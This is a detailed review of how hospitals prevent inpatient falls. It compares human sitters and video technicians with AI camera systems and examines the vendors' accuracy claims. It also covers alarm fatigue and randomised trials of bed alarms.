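*Association of Virtual Nurses' Workflow and Cognitive Fatigue During Inpatient Encounters* (Khairat, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing how soon observers tire, although it covers a different job. Virtual nurses handle admissions and discharges over video and spend much of their time in the electronic record. The researchers tracked the pupils of four virtual nurses during 12-hour shifts and treated unusually small pupils as a sign of fatigue. The first sign came within 9.8 minutes in three quarters of discharges and within 11.9 minutes in three quarters of admissions. The researchers recommend short breaks every 15 minutes or between patients.

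The study was almost certain to find early fatigue because it counted an instance whenever pupil size dropped more than 1.5 standard deviations below the recording's average. If pupil sizes followed a bell curve, about 7% of readings would fall below that line even in someone fully rested. Pupils also shrink when a screen gets brighter. The study is therefore weak evidence for a 15-minute limit, even for virtual nurses.

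Air traffic control has had much longer to work out its break schedules, but *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* reports that the evidence there often appears contradictory too, partly because the work varies so much. A hospital that gives technicians frequent breaks is making a reasonable guess, but it needs someone to take over the screens, and every break adds a handover.

### Sitters who are present but cannot help

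A sitter with only one patient to watch can still be inattentive or slow to react. Relias Media's *Sitter inattention still can let falls happen* lists shortcomings that a safety analyst found in Pennsylvania's fall reports. In some cases, the sitter was out of reach when the patient fell from a chair or the side of the bed. In others, the sitter left the room without arranging cover, and staff later found the patient on the floor. Some patients' legs gave way while they were walking, with the sitter elsewhere in the room or in the hallway. Only some of these are failures of vigilance, since a sitter across the room may see the fall but reach the patient too late.

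There seem to be no good figures on how often sitters fall asleep or look at their phones. Training is uneven. *Use of Sitters for Patient Safety in a Veteran Population* (Kresevic and Burant, 2020) surveyed 22 sitters and 56 nurses at a veterans' hospital. It found that 55% of the sitters and 34% of the nurses had training in delirium, though a difference that size could be due to chance in such a small survey. Sitters were also far more likely than nurses to associate sitter use with dementia (59% against 13%) and with weakness (67% against 18%). The sitters may have known more about why these patients needed sitters, or the nurses may have had other patients in mind.

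In one study that Stephen and colleagues reviewed, some technicians felt ill-equipped to talk to nurses, did not know the medical terms and were uncomfortable monitoring certain patients. Several hospitals have introduced competency tests or simulations for technicians.

### What a person does besides detecting movement

A good observer can sometimes deal with a patient's reason for getting up before the patient tries to. A sitter who sees a patient plucking at the blanket and glancing at the bathroom door can ask whether she needs the toilet and call someone to take her. This may be the greatest advantage of having a person there, especially since so many falls happen on the way to the toilet. The benefit is hard to find in studies because researchers mostly count falls, calls and staff hours, which don't show when a need was met early.

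People also notice things nobody asked them to look for. Stephen and colleagues list seizures, self-harm, drug use and patients pulling out medical devices among the problems technicians have caught while watching for falls. Software that recognises only bed exits would miss a seizure in bed.

Talking works for some patients. In two studies of acute wards, technicians gave 1.2 to 10 verbal redirections per shift but also called nurses 7 to 11 times, so speech often did not replace a visit. One hospital retrained its technicians to speak to patients more. Some patients are startled by a voice from an intercom, and one programme excluded people who already heard voices. Part of this work is easy to automate, since some systems already play recorded prompts in the patient's own language, but answering a frightened patient's questions is harder.

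An observer can also learn what is normal for a particular patient. Suppose a man sits on the edge of his bed every evening to watch television and has never tried to stand. A sitter who has spent two evenings with him knows this, and would worry if he reached for his shoes. A technician who has just taken over 12 patients may not know it unless a colleague passed it on. Patients in the acute studies stayed on video for only about 2.5 to 3.3 days, or five to seven 12-hour shifts that would be split among different technicians.

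Ward staff seem to value what a sitter adds. In a survey of 55 staff that Harerimana and Mchunu cite, only about 13% rated video as equal to a person in the room. This is only opinion, and hospitals that replaced sitters with video have generally not seen falls increase. Existing studies have not been able to show that understanding the patient prevents many falls.

### Supervising software that rarely needs help

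Software does not get bored or tired, so if the camera's view is equally good, it should detect a bed exit as reliably at the end of a night shift as at the start. But someone still has to deal with the exits it misses. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* notes that vigilance tasks are becoming more common as technology takes over moment-to-moment work and people supervise it.

In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not automate. One of these is checking that the machine works. She cited vigilance research suggesting that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm could do the watching, but then somebody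 has to notice when the alarm fails. The other part is taking over in an emergency, which needs skills that people lose when they seldom use them, so the most reliable systems may need the best-trained operators.

Later research on driving supports the first half of her argument. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, drivers whose vigilance has declined are likely to stop monitoring the automation and do something else. But the results on mental load suggest that a supervisor with a moderate amount to do might stay alert. None of this research tested hospital observers, and it is still unknown whether technicians become worse at spotting restlessness when software does the first check.

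Software may make one part of the observer's job easier. On the invented ward from the start of the report, 60% of alerts were real, so rarity would hardly be a problem for someone judging them. But the software also missed 10 of the month's 100 exits. An observer watching the video for those would have one to find every three days, instead of about three a day without the software. If the software's sensitivity improved to 99%, it would miss only one exit a month, and the observer would be even less likely to be looking when it happened.

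Most hospitals in the AI studies avoided this problem by having nobody watch and sending alerts straight to ward nurses. The nurses can judge the alerts they receive, but if the software misses an exit, they may not find out until they hear the fall.

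## How AI detects a bed exit or a fall, and what it misses

Monitoring software has to turn a stream of images into a decision about whether to call a nurse. It usually does this in six steps:

1. A camera or depth sensor captures images of the room.
2. The software finds the people and the bed.
3. It estimates the patient's posture.
4. It works out what the patient is doing from how the posture changes over time.
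5. It compares the result with a threshold.
6. If the result passes the threshold, it sends an alert.

A mistake at any step can mean nobody comes. Systems also differ in what they look for. Some try to predict that a patient will leave the bed, some detect the exit as it happens, and some recognise a person already on the floor.

### From image to alert

A depth camera, such as Microsoft's Kinect, projects infrared light to measure how far away each point in the room is. The resulting image shows the shape of a patient sitting up but little of their face. According to *Monitoring Hospital Rooms for Safety Using Depth Images* (2012), researchers acted out falls in a patient room and then collected Kinect data from real patients in six rooms.

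The American company Ocuvera uses depth cameras to predict bed exits. *Automated Depth Video Monitoring For Fall Reduction* (Brown Kramer, Sabalka and colleagues, 2020) describes how its software works. Four of the paper's five authors worked for the company. The software marks pixels that have recently moved and pixels that look like part of a head. It groups neighbouring pixels into people and objects, follows each group from image to image, and labels one group as the patient, partly by where it first appeared. Someone who was in the bed from the start is more likely to be the patient than someone who walked into the picture. When a nurse reaches out to help, her arm can cause the software to join two people into one group. The software can also split a patient into two groups if their head and feet move before their torso.

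*Video-Based Inpatient Fall Risk Assessment* (Wang, Armin and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple way to estimate fall risk from a patient's posture. The software marks 17 points on the body, finds the edges of the bed, and measures how far each knee is inside or outside the nearer edge. Using the knee measurement alone, it correctly sorted 94.4% of images into "at risk" and "not at risk" of falling. Adding the head's distance from the edge and all 17 body points raised this to 97.2%. A neural network given the whole image without the body points sorted only 65.8% correctly.

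Some commercial systems don't use body points. Ocuvera's software identifies only the head, because bedding, rails and tray tables often hide the limbs. The SMART AI Patient Sitter, from the Singapore company SmartPeep, uses a neural network to classify each whole image by what the patient is doing, for example whether they are lying in bed, sitting on its edge or walking off, according to *AI-based patient monitoring for fall prevention in stroke patients* (Danial, Chow and colleagues, 2025).

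A single image of someone sitting on the edge of a bed does not show whether they are getting up or settling down, so the SMART system applies timing rules to its sequence of labels. Its developers rejected neural networks designed to analyse sequences because they need more computing power. Ocuvera's software stores yes-or-no answers, such as whether a leg is hanging off the bed and whether anyone else is in the room. A decision tree uses the recent answers to determine when to alert.

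LookDeep Health, a Californian company, analyses one ordinary video image per second. *Continuous Patient Monitoring with AI* (Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company's software draws boxes around people, beds and chairs, labels each person as patient, staff or other, and measures movement between images. Simple rules then combine the results. For example, a patient is "alone" if the software counts fewer than two people on average and at least one of them is a patient. The software smooths its results over five seconds so that one bad image does not change them.

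The threshold determines how much evidence the software needs before it sends an alert. A lower threshold catches more exits but produces more false alerts. Ocuvera's developers used to accept a change only if it improved both sensitivity and positive predictive value, and they argued at length whenever one rose and the other fell. They now use a single score that combines sensitivity with the number of alerts per day and gives sensitivity much more weight. To set that weight, the company had to decide roughly how many extra alerts it would accept to avoid missing one exit.

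In the SMART system, nurses enter each patient's fall risk, which partly determines which movements trigger an alert. The software alerts nurses when a high-risk patient sits up, but for a low-risk patient it mainly alerts them to a fall or a long absence from bed at night. If a nurse enters too low a risk, the software may not send an alert for a movement it can detect.

The alert goes to a phone, a screen at the nurses' station or a panel in the corridor. Ocuvera's software holds back alerts when a nurse is already helping the patient, and the SMART system cancels them when it recognises a staff uniform at the bedside.

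### Before the exit, during it, or after the fall

Among the main systems, Ocuvera's gives the earliest warning. The median time from its first alert to the bed exit was 28 seconds across 318 unattended exits by 64 patients. Brown Kramer and colleagues counted only exits in which the patient began lying down and was alone throughout, so the figure does not cover patients already sitting on the edge of the bed. The system covered only beds until the company added chairs in December 2021, according to *Nurses’ Experience Implementing an Automated Video Monitoring System to Decrease the Risk*.

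Verso Vision, a system tested in Bergamo, Italy, mostly detects exits as they happen. It alerts a nurse when a patient moves their legs out of bed, walks a few steps away from it, leaves the room, stays in the toilet longer than a preset time or falls (Gervasi, Perego and colleagues, 2025, *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients*). The SMART system also combines exit alerts with fall alerts.

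The Korean AI-PAM system, which Lee and colleagues studied on a cancer ward, mainly detects people lying or sitting on the floor. Its alerts for squatting and bending might sometimes come before a fall, but an alert about someone already on the floor cannot prevent that fall and can only bring help sooner.

A cheap pressure sensor can also detect an empty bed. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device*, a study of patients on a geriatric ward, reports a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 68% for a sensor placed across the mattress. Nurses counted the alarms and could easily have overlooked an exit that didn't set one off. Even so, the sensor's results look no worse than those of the early Ocuvera system. The camera's advantage may be that it warns staff while the patient is still in bed.

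### What the accuracy figures count

The published figures look similar at first, but the researchers counted different things.

| System | Sensitivity | Alerts that were real | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocuvera, small hospitals | 97.4% | 59.4% | Unattended bed exits; 4,190 alerts |
| Ocuvera, academic medical centre | 98.4% | Not given | Bed exits in a pilot with over 650 patients |
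| SMART AI Patient Sitter | 100% | 95.3% | 1,439 alerts for 30 patients |
| Verso Vision | 5 of 5 | No false fall alerts observed | Patients who fell in monitored beds |
| AI-PAM | 99.7% | Not given | Fall images in a performance test |
| LookDeep | 73.3% | 100% | About 30 falls on video |

Ocuvera has the most informative figures for bed exits. The company measured sensitivity at the small hospitals during a baseline period, when the software ran but nurses received no alerts. This matters because once a nurse responds to an alert, nobody can know whether the patient would otherwise have got up. To measure positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were real, one or two nurses watched the video of each alert from the later period, when staff received the alerts. An alert counted as real if at least one reviewer thought the patient's behaviour justified checking on them. By this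 fairly generous standard, 2,487 of 4,190 alerts (59%) were real. Harerimana and Mchunu give a range of 56% to 59% from two reports on the system, and the company says later installations exceeded 70%.

The 97.4% sensitivity is less certain than the decimal place suggests. If the software has trouble detecting the way one patient gets up, it may miss that patient repeatedly, so ten exits by one person provide less evidence than one exit each by ten people. Brown Kramer and colleagues describe another test, on 4,677 exits, in which sensitivity was 92.9%. The margin of error was 5 percentage points when they allowed for differences between patients, but would have been 1 point if they had treated every exit as independent. On a ward with 100 unattended exits a month, a sensitivity of 97.4% would mean two or three misses, while 92.9% would mean about seven, with a plausible range from 2 to 12.

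The SMART system's results come from a pilot with 30 stroke patients in Malaysia, and at least one author is affiliated with SmartPeep. Staff confirmed 67 of the 1,439 alerts as false, which gives the reported false-alarm rate of 4.66%. But they attended or verified only 732 alerts. If they could recognise a false alarm only by checking it, the rate should be 67 out of 732, or 9.2%. That would still be much better than Ocuvera's early result, though the two studies may have defined a real alert differently.

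The pilot's 100% detection rate is harder to believe. Danial and colleagues describe no independent record of bed exits, such as a complete review of the video, that would have revealed a miss. Their figures also conflict. They report a median of 117 attempts to leave the bed per patient, so at least 15 of the 30 patients made 117 or more. That is at least 1,755 attempts, more than the total number of alerts. The median may be a misprint, since its range is identical to the range for a different measurement. If it is correct, several hundred attempts set off no alert, perhaps because staff had chosen less sensitive settings for some patients.

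AI-PAM's 99.7% detection rate comes from a test by a Korean telecommunications association and covers only images of falls. Lee and colleagues note that the test results included no sensitivity, specificity or overall accuracy. The detection rate is weak evidence of accuracy without results for images of people who had not fallen, because software that raised an alert for every image would score 100%.

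### Why five out of five is weak evidence

Gervasi and colleagues report that five patients in beds monitored by Verso Vision fell. The system had identified all five as at risk and alerted the nurses each time, but the nurses did not arrive soon enough. Five patients are too few to estimate the system's sensitivity precisely.

A system with a true sensitivity of 80% misses one patient in five on average, but it would still catch all five in about a third of studies this small (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). This assumes that its success with one patient does not affect its success with the next.

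The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the sensitivity at which a perfect record would have only a 2.5% chance:

p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.478

The interval therefore runs from about 48% to 100%. Five successes are too few to rule out that Verso Vision misses half of the patients who fall, but they don't show that it does. To raise the lower limit to 90%, the system would have to catch about 35 falls in a row. The hospital had five falls in its monitored beds in three months, so at that rate the study would take about 21 months.

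Gervasi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out missed events. They report no false alarms, but they seem to mean only that no patient set off a fall alert without falling. They do not say how many times the system reported an attempted bed exit, so its positive predictive value for exits is unknown.

### Why wards are harder than laboratories

Lee and colleagues note that fall-detection software has often exceeded 90% accuracy, and sometimes approached 100%, but mostly on recordings made in controlled laboratory conditions. Developers use such recordings partly because real falls are scarce. Ocuvera spent three years getting its first patient video and another two collecting 200,000 hours of it. At the company's figure of about four falls per 1,000 patient-days, that video would contain only about 33 falls. It contains thousands of bed exits, so developers can work with those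 much more easily.

Many researchers ask volunteers to act instead. Wang and colleagues filmed people climbing out of bed, turning over and falling in a simulated hospital room. They then split the images randomly into training and test sets, so the software could learn from one image of a person and be tested on an almost identical one. They had also balanced the two classes by duplicating images and adding noise, which could put near-copies in both sets. Their 97.2% result therefore probably overstates how well the software would do with a new person, let alone a real patient.

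Ocuvera puts all of each patient's video in either the training set or the test set, so it can test whether the software works for new patients. Brown Kramer and colleagues say they would need data from more hospitals to test it the same way on new hospitals.

Patients in hospital rooms also look different from people in ordinary photographs. LookDeep compared a standard person detector with versions it had trained on hospital images. It used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is 1 for a perfect detector. The standard detector scored 0.41 on hospital images, and the latest trained version scored 0.91.

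Several features of a ward make detection harder:

- **Blankets and equipment.** These can hide the legs, whose movement is often the first sign that a patient is getting up. Wang and colleagues warn that estimates of body position can be unreliable in cluttered patient rooms.
- **Curtains.** A closed curtain can block the camera's view. On the Korean ward, staff close the curtains for procedures, and the system then blurs the video further for privacy. Lee and colleagues do not report how this affects detection.
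- **Darkness.** LookDeep's cameras switch to near-infrared at night. An older version of its software judged whether patients were alone with 84% accuracy by day and 80% by night, a small drop compared with the variation between patient-days.
- **Shared rooms.** The software has to keep track of which person belongs in which bed. AI-PAM does this from the beds' locations. Under LookDeep's rule for being alone, a roommate in view would count as company.
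- **Visitors.** A visitor would also stop the patient from counting as alone, even if the visitor could not catch them. In the Malaysian pilot, the only recorded fall happened while the patient's relatives were there. He was sitting on the edge of the bed and suddenly tried to stand.

Bathrooms usually have no cameras. This was the case on the Korean ward and in the Californian care homes in *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*. Brown Kramer and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of hospital falls happened in the bathroom after the patient had left a bed or chair. Without a camera there, software that only recognises falls would miss all of these. Software that predicts exits could still alert a nurse when the patient sets off, and Verso Vision's toilet timer gives staff a reason to check on someone who has been gone too long.

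Some faults appear only after a system has run for days. Ocuvera's software occasionally misidentified the bed and kept using the wrong location, sometimes for long periods. The company's tests did not reveal this because they used short clips, in which the error was very rare. The developers fixed the problem by making the software find the bed again whenever the room has been still for 30 seconds. Switching to a new camera model caused other problems. Its motion detection initially produced more false positives, and one of its modes cut off the corners of the image, which worsened all the main performance measures in a simulation.

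### Why the true miss rate is seldom known

Measuring how many falls the AI misses requires a separate record of everything that happened, because a missed fall, unlike a false alert, may leave no record to check.

Hospitals usually have only incident reports of falls, which can leave out those that nobody saw. Brown Kramer and colleagues cite an estimate that over 80% of hospital falls may be unobserved, while Giles and colleagues gave a figure of 68%. Lee and colleagues relied entirely on incident reports and acknowledge that they may have missed unobserved falls. Comparing incident reports with the camera's detections would not reveal falls that both missed.

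Reviewing all the video would be better, but reviewers also miss things. Ocuvera's staff watch recordings at high speed and mark each bed exit. To save computing time, the company tests its software on all the marked exits plus a random sample of the remaining video. The sample contained a handful of exits that nobody had marked, and from these the developers estimated that reviewers had originally missed hundreds. For example, if a sample covers 1% of the remaining video and contains three unmarked exits, there are probably about 300 altogether.

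When reviewers overlook bed exits, software can look better than it is. The exits they miss are probably quick or partly hidden, which may also make them hard for the software to detect, so leaving them out of the test would raise the measured sensitivity. A random sample reduces the problem, but someone still has to recognise the exits in it.

The most reliable way to measure what the software misses would be to run it for several weeks without sending its alerts to nurses, while people review a random sample of the video without knowing when the software responded. Nurses would have to keep using their normal precautions throughout. Bed exits are common, so measuring sensitivity to them would take little video, but measuring sensitivity to falls would take far longer. Stephen and colleagues found that automated alert systems had been studied only in small pilots, which are unlikely to include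 enough falls.

### LookDeep's accurate parts and missed falls

LookDeep has published results for the separate parts of its system and for falls. Everyone who wrote its 2024 and 2026 papers was a current or former employee. The hospital group that used the system funded the 2024 study under a business agreement to support the system's development and deployment.

In the 2024 results, the latest software scored well on 10,000 images held back from training, with F1 scores of 0.92 for finding people and furniture, 0.98 for identifying patients and 0.92 for deciding whether a patient was alone. But Gabriel and colleagues did not report that year how often the system detected a fall or how many alerts were false, and neither figure can be inferred from scores on individual images. If detecting a fall required five steps that each worked 95% of the time and failed independently, the system would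 detect only 77% of falls. Real errors are not independent, and smoothing can correct some of them, but the example shows why a whole system can perform worse than its parts.

In *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2026) also tested fall detection. The software's sensitivity was 73.3%, consistent with detecting 22 of 30 falls, so it missed about one in four. With so few falls, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 54% to 88%. The software also often misjudged where the patient was, with an F1 score of 0.528 for position. In a larger set of 91 falls, there were 23 in which it could not confidently determine the patient's position at the time of the alarm.

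Gabriel and colleagues conclude from the test's positive predictive value of 100% that the software generates no false fall alarms. The test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because its 31 video sequences included about 30 falls and gave the software almost no opportunity to raise a false alarm. Days of video from patients who did not fall would be a much harder test.

The reported sensitivity may also be too high. The falls in the test came from a convenience sample that the company had collected for its own quality checks. That sample is very unlikely to include falls that neither the software nor staff noticed.

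The same problem affects the main part of the 2026 study, which compares falls from beds and chairs. The researchers identified falls from the system's own alarm records, so they acknowledge that their data omit any fall the software missed. They report 4.3 falls per 1,000 hours in bed and 17.8 per 1,000 hours in a chair. The bed figure equals about 103 falls per 1,000 patient-days, more than 20 times the usual hospital rate. It is so high because the calculation includes only hours from the 42 monitoring units that had recorded a fall.

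Dividing the 40 falls by all 292,914 monitored hours gives a more ordinary rate of 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days. If the software detected only 73.3% of falls, the true rate would be about 4.5. A hospital that counted only the falls its software detected would appear safer if the software became worse at detecting them.

Gabriel and colleagues also tried to check how accurately the software recognised when a patient left a bed or chair, but none of the falls had the data needed for the comparison. This gap is important because patients had little time between getting up and falling. Ten patients who left their beds and then fell elsewhere in the room did so a median of 18 seconds after leaving the bed.

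### Tests of general vision-language models

Vision-language models are general-purpose AI models that can answer questions about images or video. A hospital could in principle ask one whether a patient had fallen, without training a special detector. The 2026 LookDeep study tried this with three of Google's Gemini models and compared them on 42 clips that all three had successfully analysed. Of these clips, 38 showed falls and four did not.

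| Model | Falls detected, of 38 | Non-falls recognised, of 4 | Average error in timing the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 4 | 9 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 4 | Under 2 minutes |

The newest of the three models detected the fewest falls but timed them most accurately. According to Gabriel and colleagues, the falls that the more cautious models missed were mostly subtle or close to furniture, including slow falls and falls in which the bed partly supported the patient. Volunteers acting out falls may rarely move this way. The best Gemini result, 84%, is higher than the 73% for LookDeep's own software, but the clips and scoring differed, so the study does not show which is better.

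These results do not yet give hospitals a reason to replace specialised detectors. The models analysed recorded clips rather than monitoring a live ward. Google's newer models may do better, but a test with only four non-falls could not show whether they would be practical. Even a model that recognised all four could have a true specificity (the share of non-falls it recognises as such) as low as 40%, by the same calculation as for Verso Vision. The number of false alerts would also depend on how often the model checked the patient. If it judged one clip a minute and was wrong about 1% of those without a fall, it would raise about 14 false alerts per patient per day.

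## False alarms and alarm fatigue

Software that detects nearly every bed exit will alert nurses thousands of times for each fall, because patients get out of bed far more often than they fall. Nurses who hear many alarms that need no action may start to respond slowly or not at all, a problem researchers call alarm fatigue.

### How many alerts there are for each fall

Take a ward with 20 monitored patients, each of whom leaves the bed unattended five times a day. Software with a sensitivity of 98% detects 98 of those 100 exits. If 58% of its alerts are real, it raises about 170 alerts a day, 71 of them false. At 3 falls per 1,000 patient-days, the ward has one fall about every 17 days, so its nurses get about 2,800 alerts for each fall. The number of patients makes no difference to this ratio:

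alerts per fall = (exits per patient-day × sensitivity ÷ positive predictive value) ÷ falls per patient-day

= (5 × 0.98 ÷ 0.58) ÷ 0.003 ≈ 2,800

The five exits a day are an assumption, and doubling them would double the result. The sensitivity and positive predictive value are typical of those Harerimana and Mchunu give for Ocuvera's depth cameras. The fall rate is at the low end of the usual hospital range and includes falls in bathrooms and corridors, some of which a bed-exit alert could not prevent.

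Better software would still raise many alerts for each fall. If 70% of alerts were real, there would be about 2,300 per fall. Even perfect software would raise 100 alerts a day, or about 1,700 per fall, nearly all for patients who would have got up safely.

The ratio changes much more with the kind of patient:

| Patients | Falls per 1,000 patient-days | Alerts per fall | Time between falls, 20 patients |
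|---|---|---|---|
| The ward above | 3 | 2,800 | 17 days |
| Patients on video in the Connecticut study | 4.6 | 1,800 | 11 days |
| Psychogeriatric units, lowest rate | 17 | 500 | 3 days |
| Psychogeriatric units, highest rate | 67 | 130 | 18 hours |

Only the fall rate varies in this table. Patients who fall often probably also get up often, so the real differences may be smaller. If patients on the psychogeriatric unit with the lowest rate left their beds ten times a day, there would be about 1,000 alerts per fall, not 500.

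*Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) compared a pressure mat beside the bed with a ceiling radar that uses AI to recognise bed exits, both used on a Swiss ward for patients with delirium. The radar raised 9.8 warnings per patient per day, close to the 8.4 in the example, and the mat raised 12.3. There were about 850 warnings per fall with the radar and 540 with the mat. The mat's ratio is lower only because patients in its rooms fell about twice as often, so a hospital should not judge a system by warnings per fall alone.

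The radar may not have caused the difference in falls. The mat rooms had only about 17 falls and the radar rooms 12, staff assigned patients to whichever room was free, and the ward's team had helped develop the radar.

Many alerts with no fall afterwards are still useful, since the nurse may have prevented one or taken the patient to the toilet. If the alerts in the example prevent one fall per 1,000 patient-days, nurses would answer about 8,400 alerts to prevent that fall. At the Swiss ward's average of about three minutes in the room per warning, this would take 420 hours. Giving every patient a sitter for those 1,000 patient-days would take 24,000 hours. The alerts could therefore be worthwhile despite the large number per fall prevented, if nurses keep answering them.

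### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the alert threshold catches more exits, but each further reduction adds more false alerts per extra exit caught. The middle row of the table below shows the ward from the example, and the other two rows are invented.

| Threshold | Exits detected, of 100 | Exits missed | False alerts a day | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85 | 15 | 15 | 85% |
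| Middle | 98 | 2 | 71 | 58% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 200 | 33% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 13 more exits and adds 56 false alerts, or about four for each additional exit. Lowering it from middle to low catches one more exit and adds 129 false alerts. Catching the last few exits adds the most false alerts because those exits look most like ordinary movement, such as a patient turning over.

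The best threshold depends on how much worse someone considers a missed exit than a false alert. If they consider a miss 20 times as bad, the middle of the three thresholds is best. At 200 times as bad, the low threshold is best, and at three times as bad, the high one is.

A hospital and a vendor may well weigh missed falls and false alerts differently. Every false alert uses nursing time that the hospital pays for and takes nurses away from other patients. The vendor does not pay for that time, but it could lose a customer or face a lawsuit over a fall that its software missed. It can also advertise a high sensitivity. It therefore has reason to prefer a low alert threshold, though not an extremely low one, because nurses may stop using a system that constantly interrupts them.

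Hospitals can also use too many alarms. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of bed, chair and wearable alarms. Some nurses doubted that the alarms worked but used them because they feared blame if a patient fell without one. In one approach, known as "guilty unless proven innocent", hospital staff used an alarm for every patient until they judged that patient safe to walk alone.

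A lower threshold can even reduce the number of patients nurses reach. Suppose nurses answer 80% of alerts at the middle threshold but only 70% at the low one, because it produces so many more. They would reach the patient in about 78 of the 100 exits at the middle threshold and about 69 at the low one, even though the software detects one more exit at the low threshold.

### The randomised trial of bed alarms

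The best evidence on whether alarms prevent falls comes from older devices, mostly pressure pads that sound when a patient's weight leaves the bed. In 2012 Ronald Shorr, an epidemiologist at the University of Florida, and colleagues published a trial of 27,672 patients on 16 units of an American community hospital. They paired units with similar fall rates and randomly chose one unit in each pair to receive training and technical support for bed alarms. The other units also had alarms, but nobody promoted their use.

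Over 18 months, the units with support used alarms on 64.4 of every 1,000 patient-days and the others on 1.8, but falls did not decrease. The risk ratio for the change in falls was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), where 1 would mean no difference between the groups, so the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Injuries and the use of physical restraints did not differ either. Kulkarni, a hospital physician who reviewed the trial, notes that it was too small to reliably detect the effect the researchers were looking for. According to Medical Xpress' *Bed alarms not proven to prevent patient falls in hospitals, researchers say* (2012), Shorr said it was "not well-founded" to think that heavy spending on bed alarms could eliminate falls.

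Even the units with support used alarms on only about 6% of patient-days. If the patients with alarms were three times as likely to fall as the others, they would account for about 17% of falls. An alarm that halved their risk would then reduce the unit's total falls by less than 10%, a change too small for this trial to detect. The result is good evidence that promoting bed alarms does not greatly reduce a ward's falls, but weaker evidence that an alarm never helps the patient who has one.

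Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, tested taking alarms away. They randomly assigned 18 Australian wards to reduce or eliminate their use of alarms. Hospital representatives decided beforehand that an increase of 2 falls per 1,000 patient-days would be too many. The trial narrowly ruled out an increase that large on wards assigned to reduce alarms, but not on wards assigned to eliminate them, where the estimated increase was 0.90 and the confidence interval ran from a decrease of 2.41 to an increase of 4.21. Many wards did not keep to their targets. Patients on the wards assigned to eliminate alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

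*Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 randomised studies to get a more precise estimate. It found a fall rate ratio of 0.93 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.04). If that estimate is right, alarms would prevent about two falls a year on a full 30-bed ward. The ratio for falls with injury was 1.00. Shorr and several of the Australian researchers worked on both this review and the 2025 trial, so the two are not fully independent.

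### How far the bed-alarm results apply to cameras

Like bed alarms, camera alerts still depend on somebody reaching the patient. The share of alerts that are false may not be much lower with cameras, either. Pu and colleagues cite an observational study in which 52% of alarms on Australian wards were false, compared with about 42% of alerts in the camera example. The two studies may have defined a false alarm differently.

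The main reason to expect better results from cameras is that some alert staff earlier. Ocuvera's software gives a median of 28 seconds' warning before a patient leaves the bed, whereas a pressure pad usually sounds once the patient is already getting up. Pu and colleagues accept that imaging systems might do better than the pads they studied if staff could reach patients sooner without more false alarms. But newer technology does not guarantee better results. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, the protocol for the Australian trial, describes an earlier trial of wireless motion-sensor alarms. The odds of a patient falling were 1.54 times as high with the sensors, though the increase was not statistically significant.

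Harerimana and Mchunu cite before-and-after studies of Ocuvera's system that report drops of 46% to 54% in unassisted falls. Those results are much better than any from the randomised trials of bed alarms. However, fall alarms, including bed alarms, also looked effective when Haines and colleagues included non-randomised studies, and the apparent benefit disappeared after they adjusted for weaknesses in study design.

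Studies registered in advance reported less favourable results. In unregistered studies, the last few fall rates before data collection ended were unusually low. Haines and colleagues suspect that some researchers stopped collecting data after a good month, although the alarms might also have become more effective over time. Only one of the 23 comparisons that used video was randomised. The bed-alarm trials are therefore a good reason to distrust large benefits reported in uncontrolled camera studies, though they don't prove that cameras fail.

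### Whether false alarms slow nurses down

Shorr blamed alarm fatigue for his trial's result. Fierce Healthcare's *Preventing patient falls more valuable than bed alarms* quotes him comparing bed alarms to car alarms, which people hear so often that they become desensitised. His explanation is plausible, but the trial's main outcomes were falls, injuries and restraints, not how quickly nurses responded.

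Christopher Bonafide and colleagues analysed video from a children's hospital to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms from bedside monitors. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), nurses took over 10 minutes on average to respond, and fewer than 1% of the alarms needed any action. These figures don't show whether the unnecessary alarms caused the slow responses.

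An earlier study by Bonafide's team (2015) tested that link more directly. Nurses responded more slowly when more alarms in the preceding two hours had needed no action. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but the nurses might also have been busier during those hours, or have known that a particular child's sensor kept slipping. Ignoring an alarm because the sensor keeps slipping may be good judgement, but it becomes dangerous if the child then deteriorates.

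These findings may not transfer well to bed-exit alerts, because bedside monitors sound far more often and more of their alarms are false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day in intensive care, of which 86% to 99.5% may be false. A nurse with two such patients would hear 300 to 800 alarms a day. A ward nurse with five patients on the camera system in the example would get about 42 alerts a day, more than half of them real. But each of those alerts may send the nurse to another room, whereas someone at the bedside can silence a monitor within seconds.

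Fall alarms seem to lose their effect when wards overuse them, but the evidence comes mainly from what staff say. In the studies that Stephen and colleagues reviewed, nurses felt less committed to responding when there were too many alarms. Some care-home staff switched alarms off, left dead batteries in them or said their pagers were broken. Some patients set off their alarms on purpose because it brought a nurse faster.

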